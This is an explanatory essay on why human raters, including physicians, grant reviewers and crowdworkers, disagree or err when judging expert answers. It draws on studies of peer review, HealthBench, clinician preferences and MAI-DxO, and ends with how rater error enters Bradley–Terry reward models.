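|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 78% | 1 | 1 |
| Abroad, in English, in an English-speaking country | 51% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Abroad, in English, in another country | 21% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Abroad, in another language | 23% | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The odds are relative to UK graduates and are adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. The pass rates in the first column are unadjusted and also include candidates who took a recorded consultation assessment that replaced the OSCE.

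The gap was nearly as wide on the knowledge test, where accents should not matter, as in the clinical assessment, so examiners' reactions to accents are unlikely to explain all of it. Being taught in English also made little difference on its own, since doctors taught in English in countries where most people speak another language did about as badly as those taught in other languages. Differences in medical training, familiarity with British practice and the effort of taking any examination in a second language could all contribute.

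Examiner bias could still contribute to the clinical gap. Before adjustment for the candidates' backgrounds, the gap was wider in the clinical assessment than on the knowledge test. Bias would produce that pattern, but so would weaker communication. Tzortziou Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that partly attributed the higher failure rate to unclear explanations and misunderstandings, and family doctors do need to explain things clearly. The figures therefore don't establish whether the examiners were biased.

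When a model scores lower in Arabic than in English, developers have difficulty telling whether the raters are reacting to awkward wording or the answers are really worse.

### Warmth and clinical quality in six languages

*Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI*, a 2026 preprint, examined whether an answer's warmth predicts its medical quality. Four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) answered 21 patient questions in English, Hebrew, French, Russian, Arabic and Thai. Two physicians for each language scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated each of the 504 answers from 1 to 5 separately for accuracy, safety, referral to care, suitability for the local culture and setting, and empathy.

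The patient's language accounted for 27.5% of the variation in a combined score for clinical substance, while the choice of chatbot accounted for 3.5%. Language accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in empathy, so the chatbots seemed about equally warm in every language even though the medical quality varied. Catastrophic ratings made up 3.6% of ratings in English and 15.5% in Hebrew and Thai.

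Empathy scores did not predict these failures. The study's AUC was 0.49, which means that someone who compared an answer with a catastrophic safety rating to one without, and guessed that the less empathetic answer was the dangerous one, would be right about half the time. This might be simply because nearly all the answers were warm, but a patient or lay rater who trusted the warmer answer would still be no safer.

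Most of the failures were omissions, which are especially hard for lay readers to notice. None of the 24 answers to a question about a stroke conveyed how urgent treatment was. Four chatbots answered in six languages, so the 24 must include the English answers, and translation did not cause this omission. Only 34.5% of the relevant non-English answers gave the correct local emergency number, though none gave the American 911 by default. None of the 120 answers checked for particular key facts confidently misstated one.

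The size of the language effect is less certain than it looks, because different physicians scored each language. If the two Hebrew-speaking physicians were stricter about safety than the two English-speaking ones, the Hebrew answers would look worse than they were. The Hebrew-speaking physicians were probably not stricter overall, since that should have lowered the empathy scores too, but they could have been strict about safety and generous about tone. The English and Polish comparison avoided this problem by using the same experts for both languages.

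The gap may also depend on what raters are scoring. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, a study of dental emergencies, found only slightly higher accuracy in English than in Arabic and Chinese. In the six-language study, scores differed most between languages on suitability for the local setting and much less on accuracy.

### Polished errors and plain correct answers

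For the drug discussed earlier, which becomes toxic within days, one answer might say in warm, orderly paragraphs that a blood test every two weeks will keep the patient safe. Another might say, "Need blood test in 2 days, this drug build up fast." A lay rater who relies on language could easily choose the first, and the resulting preference data would reward a dangerous error and penalise a correct warning.

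AI answers in English rarely contain grammar that bad, so evaluators will more often penalize plain wording in answers written by people, such as physicians who type hurried replies. Evaluators could also mark a model down for style when it works in a language it handles poorly, or when it gives a short answer because that is enough.

Wu and Aji asked raters to score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this helped less than they had hoped. GPT-4 became better at judging accuracy, but the crowdworkers did not. The crowdworkers rated the accuracy of short correct answers at 963 and of short answers with several major errors at 955. The experts distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much better, yet they still rated the accuracy of correct answers at 1180 in good English and 1076 with grammatical errors. Differences in content between the versions may explain some of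 that gap, but the grammar may also have influenced the experts' judgment of accuracy.

Layout can also affect scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) examines how preferences for particular formats affect training and notes that a model can usually change an answer's format more easily than it can improve the content. If raters reward tidy lists and confident headings, a model can raise its scores by producing more of them without making its medical content more accurate.

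## Peer review as a test of expert judgement

Scientists who review papers and grant proposals, like people who rate specialist AI answers, judge long technical texts without an answer key. Most of these reviewers know the field, so their errors and disagreements suggest what problems would remain if specialists rated every AI answer. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers must also decide whether the work is new and important, while a physician rating an answer about a drug mainly judges whether the advice is right and complete.

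### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommended half of all manuscripts, they would agree on 50% by chance and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17.

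Even these averages may be too high. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies often stayed unpublished unless their agreement was high. When the calculation gave more weight to large studies, the ICC was 0.23. Agreement did not differ significantly between disciplines. Hiding authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference either, although only three of the 44 coefficients in that analysis definitely came from journals that hid them.

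*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (2013) argues that the usual kappa makes peer review look worse than it is. On an alternative version of kappa, reviewers for a German medical journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject, where a reviewer's ability to spot faults should matter most.

### When two committees review the same paper

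Conference organisers can test the review process by having two committees review the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence did this in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 without telling the committees, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

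Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives the results of both experiments:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers, which is not far below the 35% expected in 2021 if both had accepted the same numbers of papers at random. Kappa was roughly one-third in both years. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time. When one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it more than four times in five, but a committee choosing at random would have rejected about 77% of papers.

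Such experiments take a lot of work because every paper in them needs a second set of reviewers. Huang tried to estimate the same instability from 134,912 ordinary reviews for ICLR, another machine learning conference. He used a statistical model to separate each paper's quality from the noise in its reviews, simulated two committees and counted how often they reached different decisions. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. Instability showed no robust trend from 2017 to 2025, even though annual submissions rose from 489 to 11,663.

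The method probably makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, counting only papers that received a final decision. With four reviewers per paper, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6%. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores are recorded after reviewers have seen each other's opinions, which tends to bring their scores closer together. The model wrongly attributes that convergence to the paper's quality.

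### Why grant reviewers can appear not to agree at all

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 25 real applications and found no agreement among reviewers about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from each other. Two reviewers could therefore find the same weaknesses and give very different scores.

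But all 25 applications had already won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. In symbols, the ICC is:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose that across all applications, the variance between applications is 1 and the variance from reviewers' disagreement about each application is 2, so the ICC is 1/3. Among only the best applications, the variance between applications might fall to 0.1 while reviewers disagree as much as before. The ICC would then fall to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and a small study could easily estimate it as zero. The confidence interval for Pier and colleagues' estimate ran from 0 to 0.14.

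Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 when they used the full range of applications to the NIH and to a programme run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. That figure may overstate how dependable one reviewer is. In the earlier grant studies they list, reliability exceeds 0.6 only for the average of about four reviewers' scores, and it ranges from 0 to 0.41 for a single reviewer.

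*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and that the more expert pairs agreed no more often. Raters who compare two strong AI answers are in much the same position as reviewers who score only funded applications, so greater expertise may not help them much.

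Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers score applications from 1 to 7. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. A standard formula gives the number of reviewers, $n$, whose average score would reach a reliability of 0.75 when a single review has reliability $r$:

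$$n = \frac{0.75\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-0.75)}$$

A funder would need eight reviewers per application at an $r$ of 0.29 and 14 at an $r$ of 0.18. These funders averaged between three and five.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that scores from specialists chosen for a particular application differed from one another about 15% more than scores from general panel members, who often score work outside their field. They had expected the specialists to agree more closely. The extra disagreement was less than a tenth of a point, and the specialists may have received the most complex applications. Still, the result gives a developer no reason to expect more specialised raters to agree more closely.

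General severity also explained little of the disagreement, since adjusting every reviewer's scores for strictness would have reduced it by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer responded to it, which no fixed correction for each reviewer can remove.

Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals for European Union research grants. Three reviewers scored each proposal out of 100, and their scores typically fell only about five points from their average. But small gaps between reviewers' scores do not guarantee high reliability. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest gaps of the four but also the lowest ICC, because its scores were bunched together.

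### Disagreement about importance and about correctness

These figures combine disagreement about correctness with other differences between reviewers. Two reviewers can agree that an experiment is sound but disagree about whether it was worth doing. The writing may also influence them, as the small trial of abstracts in non-standard English suggested. An editor may pair a specialist with a generalist because they will notice different things. Bornmann and colleagues quote one researcher's view that very high agreement is a bad sign, because it suggests that the reviewers are too alike and some are redundant.

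Peer review therefore probably overstates how much experts would disagree about whether an AI answer is correct. To measure how many errors experts find, researchers need texts with known errors.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers, which they sent to each reviewer one at a time. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two-thirds or more each time.

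Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the comparison unfair. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Some reviewers may have found one fatal flaw and seen no need to list the rest, but that can't explain why most of those who did not recommend rejection failed to mention this one.

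The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so differences of opinion about novelty can't explain these results. The trial had no lay group, however, so it shows that experts miss many errors but not how many more a lay reader would miss.

Adding reviewers helps less when some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, and their chances are independent. One reviewer would find 2.7 on average, and three reviewers would find 5.9 between them. Now suppose three of the errors are easy, with a 70% chance of detection, and six are hard, with a 10% chance. One reviewer would still find 2.7, but three together would find only 4.5. They would almost certainly catch the easy errors and probably miss most of the hard ones.

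The researchers also randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. According to ASAPbio, which promotes openness in scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight effect on error detection. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and likewise found that training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference.

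A tool that requires reviewers to answer specific questions may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 students and junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each completed online training, then checked one manuscript with a tool that listed details a trial report should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. The tool also required them to compare the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared these checks with the journals' original reviews, using the judgement of two experienced researchers as the reference standard.

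| | Novices with the tool | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Missing information: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Changed main outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Changed main outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

The novices caught far more omissions than the usual reviewers, but they also wrongly flagged more complete items. If 50 of 100 items were incomplete, the novices would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag about 20 complete ones, while the usual reviewers would catch 10 and wrongly flag about 12.

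The test favoured the novices because nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to check each item. A gap that a reviewer noticed but thought too minor to mention counted as a miss. The novices also checked only whether information was present, while the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper. As with OSCE checklists, the list supplied knowledge that the novices lacked, and the results do not suggest that they could have judged whether the trial's methods were sound.

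### How closeness to the topic affects judgement

A reviewer can be an expert in medicine in general and still know little about a particular paper's topic. A reviewer who works on that exact topic should understand the paper better, but may also have a stake in it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how these effects balance out at the NIH. In a simple model, they change different parts of a score:

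$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{quality}$$

Favouritism towards a reviewer's own field raises $a$, which helps every proposal in that field, good or bad. A reviewer with better information separates good proposals from bad ones more sharply, which means a higher $b$.

Li found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. A funder that insisted on impartial outsiders could therefore choose worse projects.

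Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that experts can also be harsher on proposals close to their own field. They ran a grant competition on hormone-related diseases at a US medical school, in which 142 accomplished researchers evaluated 150 short proposals. Each researcher rated 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. The evaluators worked separately, and applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities.

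The researchers measured how close each evaluator was to each proposal by comparing standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's publications. They then ranked the pairings from closest to most distant. In their strictest analysis, which adjusted for each evaluator's general severity and each proposal's average score, evaluators in the most distant pairings gave scores about 0.9 points higher than those in the closest. The random assignment makes it unlikely that close experts received worse proposals.

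Boudreau and colleagues explain experts' lower scores by suggesting that experts see more of a proposal's strengths and problems, but disproportionately more of its problems. Any scientist may see why a proposal is promising, while only someone who has used the method knows why it will probably fail. This explanation fits the scores, but no one could establish how good the proposals really were. The experts might have been more accurate, or they might have given too much weight to small faults.

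Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, even after adjustment for length, topic and the author's publication record. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals and did not depend on how close the evaluator's expertise was to the topic. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers could not assign novelty at random and the most novel ideas may have been less promising. If the penalty reflects a bias, a correct AI answer based on an unfamiliar new treatment might also receive too low a score.

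Li's NIH reviewers favoured work in their own area, whereas Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators marked such work down. The review procedures may explain the difference. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and met as a committee, so they had more opportunity to help colleagues or their field. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators did not see names or meet, so they had only the text to judge.

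Raters of AI answers usually work more like Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators, so a model could score worse only because its raters were closer to the topic and noticed more faults. This effect, like a rater's general severity, matters less when the same person compares two answers.

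## Why physicians disagree about AI answers

Peer reviewers often disagree because they have to decide what matters in a paper as well as whether it is right. HealthBench, the medical test set, gives physicians a narrower task. A physician reads a conversation, an AI model's answer and one written criterion, then marks the criterion as met or not met. A criterion might require the answer to include advice to go to hospital when there is a possible emergency. The physician does not have to weigh that advice against the answer's tone or length.

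Physicians disagree fairly often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each paired one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Pairs who graded the same case disagreed 22% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.38. That kappa is roughly double the average for journal reviewers, but still low for marks that developers may treat as correct.

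### What the unexplained variation contains

In the analysis, the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the marks, because answers met some criteria more often than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, so how strict a physician was overall mattered little. Strictness mattered more in the British physicians' examination, where it accounted for 12%, probably because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for strictness than a mark for a whole performance. Neither the criterion nor the physician's identity explains the remaining 81.8%.

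Some of this remainder comes from differences between answers that physicians agree on, but the analysis treats it as noise in their judgement because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. For example, two physicians may both pass an answer that recommends an ambulance and fail one that does not, and the difference between the answers still ends up in the remainder. The remainder also contains physicians' differing reactions to particular answers and their inconsistency from one day to the next.

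The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation is disagreement. When marks are 0 or 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. Dividing that by the total variance of the marks, 0.181, gives:

$$\frac{0.220/2}{0.181} \approx 0.61$$

About 61% of the variation comes from physicians marking the same case differently, and the other 39% comes from differences between cases that they agreed on.

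| Source of variation in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria being met more often than others | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases that physicians agreed on | about 23% |
| Physicians' general severity | 2.4% |
| Case-specific disagreement and inconsistency | about 59% |

The last row cannot be broken down further because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, and no physician graded the same case twice. When one physician passes an answer and the other fails it, they may hold different opinions that they would defend, or one of them may have skipped a line, and the marks look the same either way. Adding a third physician would show which opinion is more common, but only having the same physicians grade the case again would show whether each stands by the original mark.

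Inconsistency could be substantial. In a study cited in the analysis, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time. The analysis's estimate that inconsistency might make up 20–40% of the remainder is a guess based on this result, which comes from a different task.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

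In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when a prompt was unclear or incomplete, but hardly more often when medicine itself had no settled answer. Physicians had separately labelled 711 of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The disagreement rate was 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, and 28.0% where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information.

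Compared with cases that had no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing:

$$\frac{0.280/0.720}{0.132/0.868} \approx 2.55$$

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back and gives no other details. One physician may picture a healthy adult and pass an answer that says yes. Another may picture a patient with kidney disease and fail the same answer for not asking for more details. They agree about ibuprofen, but they grade the answer differently because they have imagined different patients. When the evidence is unsettled, however, both physicians may know that and agree that the answer should say so.

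For medical uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The comparison was also observational. Prompts that lack context may have different criteria, such as whether the model asked a follow-up question, which physicians may find harder to apply.

Adding the missing details to test questions would probably reduce disagreement, but most of it would remain. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9%, depending on the method. A statistical model using features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion predicted which cases would divide physicians only slightly better than chance, and models based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. A developer therefore can't easily identify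 contentious cases in advance and send only those to extra graders.

The analysis also found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they graded cases in their own specialty. This result is weak because the dataset did not record the physicians' specialties. The researchers had a language model assign a specialty to each prompt, then assumed that each physician practised in the specialty they had graded most often. On average, that specialty accounted for only 42% of a physician's cases. If many of these guesses were wrong, the "matched" group included many physicians grading outside their field, which could have hidden a real effect. Even a reliable null result would not show whether specialists find more errors, because the analysis measured only agreement.

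### Agreement on short answers

Physicians agree more when there is less to interpret. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used questions with a single gap to fill, taken from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered the questions, and physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. Ten physicians rated the same 200 questions without discussing them.

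Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.612. The physicians could see the flashcard's answer and use it as guidance, and most of the models' answers were only a word or a short phrase. The instructions also settled some borderline cases. For example, if the question asked which vitamin is important for blood clotting, "vitamin K" was correct and "fat-soluble vitamins" was too vague. A physician who grades a long answer to a worried patient has to decide many such points alone.

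The same physicians agreed much less about difficulty. When they rated each question easy, medium or hard, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208. Difficulty may depend partly on the physician's background, since a question about stroke is easier for a neurologist than for a paediatrician. Difficulty ratings from one or two physicians would therefore be a poor way to decide which questions need a specialist.

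The option to abstain may also have raised the agreement on correctness, because the calculation left out answers that either physician had declined to judge. In the full set of 3,800 questions, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. If the form allowed only "met" or "not met", physicians would have to guess on some of those answers, and anyone reading the data later would take the guesses for expert opinions.

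### Why the preferred answer may not be safe

Choosing the better of two answers involves more than applying one criterion, and one answer can clearly win even when both are unsafe. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians used MOOVE, a platform on which they choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them and score answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. A negative score means the content is unsafe, misleading or otherwise inadequate. Models that clinicians often preferred could still fail often on harm and accuracy.

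An expanded analysis, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), covers 26,804 preferences. It gives these failure rates for some of the models, most of which newer versions have since replaced:

| Model | Preference rank out of 12 | Failed on harmlessness | Failed on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
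| GPT-5 | 4 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The clinicians' favourite model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all 12. Across the 12 models, these rates have almost no relationship with the preference scores. (One of the study's graphs reports a correlation of −0.61, which the tabulated figures do not reproduce.)

This comparison can't show which model is safest, because the models answered different questions. Only some could read images, and clinicians gave failing marks for harm or accuracy to 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), compared with 3.6% of answers about reproductive health. A model that received many electrocardiograms would look dangerous next to one that received none. Any single average can also mislead, since a model could do well overall and still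 be unsafe for one kind of case.

It is fairer to compare the scores that the same clinician gave to both answers in a pair, as Elhassan and colleagues did for 5,168 comparisons. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons, and the one they had scored lower for accuracy in only 2.1%. But the chosen answer scored no higher than the other for harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, and no higher for accuracy in 39.0%.

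Elhassan and colleagues conclude that these votes carry no positive safety signal. That is true, but many of the votes may be harmless, because a clinician choosing between two perfectly safe answers has to decide on some other ground. The votes are a problem when both answers are unsafe, because one of them still wins. The published figures do not separate the two cases.

Other data from the platform suggest that preferences do contain some information about safety. In *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical language models, clinicians scored the answers they chose an average of 0.76 points higher for harmlessness than the answers they rejected. The gap for relevance and completeness was larger, at 1.05 points. Since the same clinicians chose and scored the answers, a good overall impression may have raised every score for the chosen answer.

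*Fully Open Meditron* also compared each clinician's votes with the consensus of the others. The average kappa was 0.32 with ties included and 0.54 without them. The two averages cover somewhat different groups of clinicians, but they suggest that much of the disagreement was about whether either answer was better.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested what best predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588 on a measure of fit where higher is better, slightly above the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers call the first three surface features and warn that the result suggests clinicians reward presentation. The evidence for this is weak. All the features combined scored only 0.731, so the two groups must overlap heavily, and the small gap between them shows little about which mattered more. Completeness is also hardly a surface feature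 in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out a warning about bleeding.

Clinicians can notice every dangerous answer and still produce a ranking that hides the danger. Suppose they compare models A and B on 100 questions, and A writes more clearly. On 97 questions, both answers are safe and A wins 65 times. On the other three, A recommends a dangerous dose and loses. A still wins 65% of the comparisons and ranks well above B. If its developer corrected all three doses and A then won those comparisons at its usual rate, its score would rise only to 67%.

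The ranking barely changes because each comparison counts as one loss, whether the losing answer was clumsy or potentially fatal. Collecting more votes would measure the 65% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the three dangerous answers. To find them, a developer needs to ask evaluators about harm separately and count the failures.

### When a model outperforms its raters

An expert can also fail to recognise a correct answer, and this becomes more likely as AI models overtake physicians on difficult diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI system asks questions, orders tests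 and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model releases information about the patient on request.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, so a team of specialists might have done much better. The simulation also did not measure whether patients would have recovered. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports a similar result from a different study, in which the model worked from text alone.

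The journal had published the correct diagnoses, so nobody needed a physician's opinion to score the test. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such answer key. Without one, the simplest way for a physician to grade MAI-DxO's diagnoses would be to diagnose each case and check whether the answers matched. On the difficult cases, the physician would match at most 36 of MAI-DxO's 83 correct diagnoses per 100 cases, even if MAI-DxO solved every case that the physician did. The physician would mark the other 47, or 57%, as wrong.

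Taking a majority vote among more physicians would not help. If each has a 36% chance of recognising a correct diagnosis, independently of the others, the chance that a majority recognises it is 30% with three physicians and 25% with five. Adding votes lowers the majority's accuracy because each physician is more likely to be wrong than right. A model that repeated the diagnosis most physicians would make could also score higher than a model that gave the correct one.

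Physicians should do better than this in practice, because checking an answer is different from solving the case. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can look it up once a model has named it, compare its usual features with the patient's results, and see whether a confirming test was positive. MAI-DxO's test measured only how well physicians solved cases, not how often they would have rejected a correct diagnosis they were shown.

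Checking an AI answer is easier than diagnosing the patient, but how much easier depends on the claim. A physician can verify a dose in a minute with a reference book. Confirming that a model was right to dismiss five other diagnoses takes much longer, because the physician has to consider each one, and that is most of the work of solving the case. Physicians, like lay readers, can also miss omissions. A good explanation can persuade a physician to accept a wrong diagnosis, so showing physicians the model's explanation may lead them to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

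A written criterion that names the disease would help, as a checklist helps an OSCE examiner. But whoever writes the criterion has to know the right diagnosis, and for a new patient, perhaps no one knows it yet.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at a Boston hospital and compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, according to EconoTimes. The comparison alone won't show which assessments are correct, since MAI-DxO and the physicians could agree and both be wrong. The researchers would also need evidence that depends on neither, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

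## How rater error enters preference data and reward models

Preference data usually record only the raters' choices, without an independent check such as a biopsy, which can show that a physician rejected a correct diagnosis. A reward model learns to predict those choices whether or not they were right. Some rater errors only weaken what the model learns, while others can make it score a wrong answer above a correct one.

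### Turning choices into rewards

Developers usually link rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' rewards, meaning how good they are, and $\beta$ is the rater's reliability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\beta r_A}$ gives the second form, the logistic function of $\beta$ times the difference in reward. If that difference is 1, a rater chooses the better answer 50% of the time when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

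Adding ten points to every reward would leave all these probabilities unchanged. Preference data can therefore reveal only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey. A rater's choice between two dangerous answers does not show that both are dangerous.

Developers don't know the rewards in advance, so they look for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable, usually treating every rater as equally reliable ($\beta = 1$). Suppose a share $p$ of raters choose A. If $d$ is the reward gap $r_A - r_B$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the average log-probability of a vote is:

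$$p \log \sigma(d) + (1-p) \log (1 - \sigma(d))$$

This is highest where its slope, $p - \sigma(d)$, is zero. At that point $\sigma(d) = p$, so the fitted gap is:

$$d = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 75% of raters choose A, A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's, and if half choose A, the rewards are equal. If fewer than half choose A, B gets the higher reward, even if A is the correct answer. A real reward model can't match the votes on every pair exactly, because one network has to score all the answers, but training pushes it towards matching them.

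### Reliability that varies with the rater and the question

A cardiologist may be very reliable on chest pain and much less so on rashes. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore lets the reliability parameter $\beta$ depend on both the rater and the pair of answers. The expertise problem is to decide which rater should judge which pair without knowing the values of $\beta$.

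One experiment tested how much the choice of teacher matters, using four artificial teachers that were each reliable on a different part of a task. The teachers compared a simulated robot's attempts to walk, and the robot learned from a reward model trained on their choices. The robot's final score averaged 259 when the program picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it picked the most reliable one. On a pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, but there were only five runs and their scores varied widely.

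The program could pick the best teacher because the researchers had defined how reliable each teacher was. The reliability of real raters isn't given in advance, and some questions may fall outside every rater's expertise. For example, a question about taking a heart drug during pregnancy could be difficult for both a cardiologist and an obstetrician.

Raters do not seem to be more reliable when they choose between two answers than when they score each one. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers both ways. Their agreement on which answer was better (kappa) was 0.40 when they chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the choice from separate scores. A student's two verdicts on the same pair (A, B or no preference) matched only 60% of the time.

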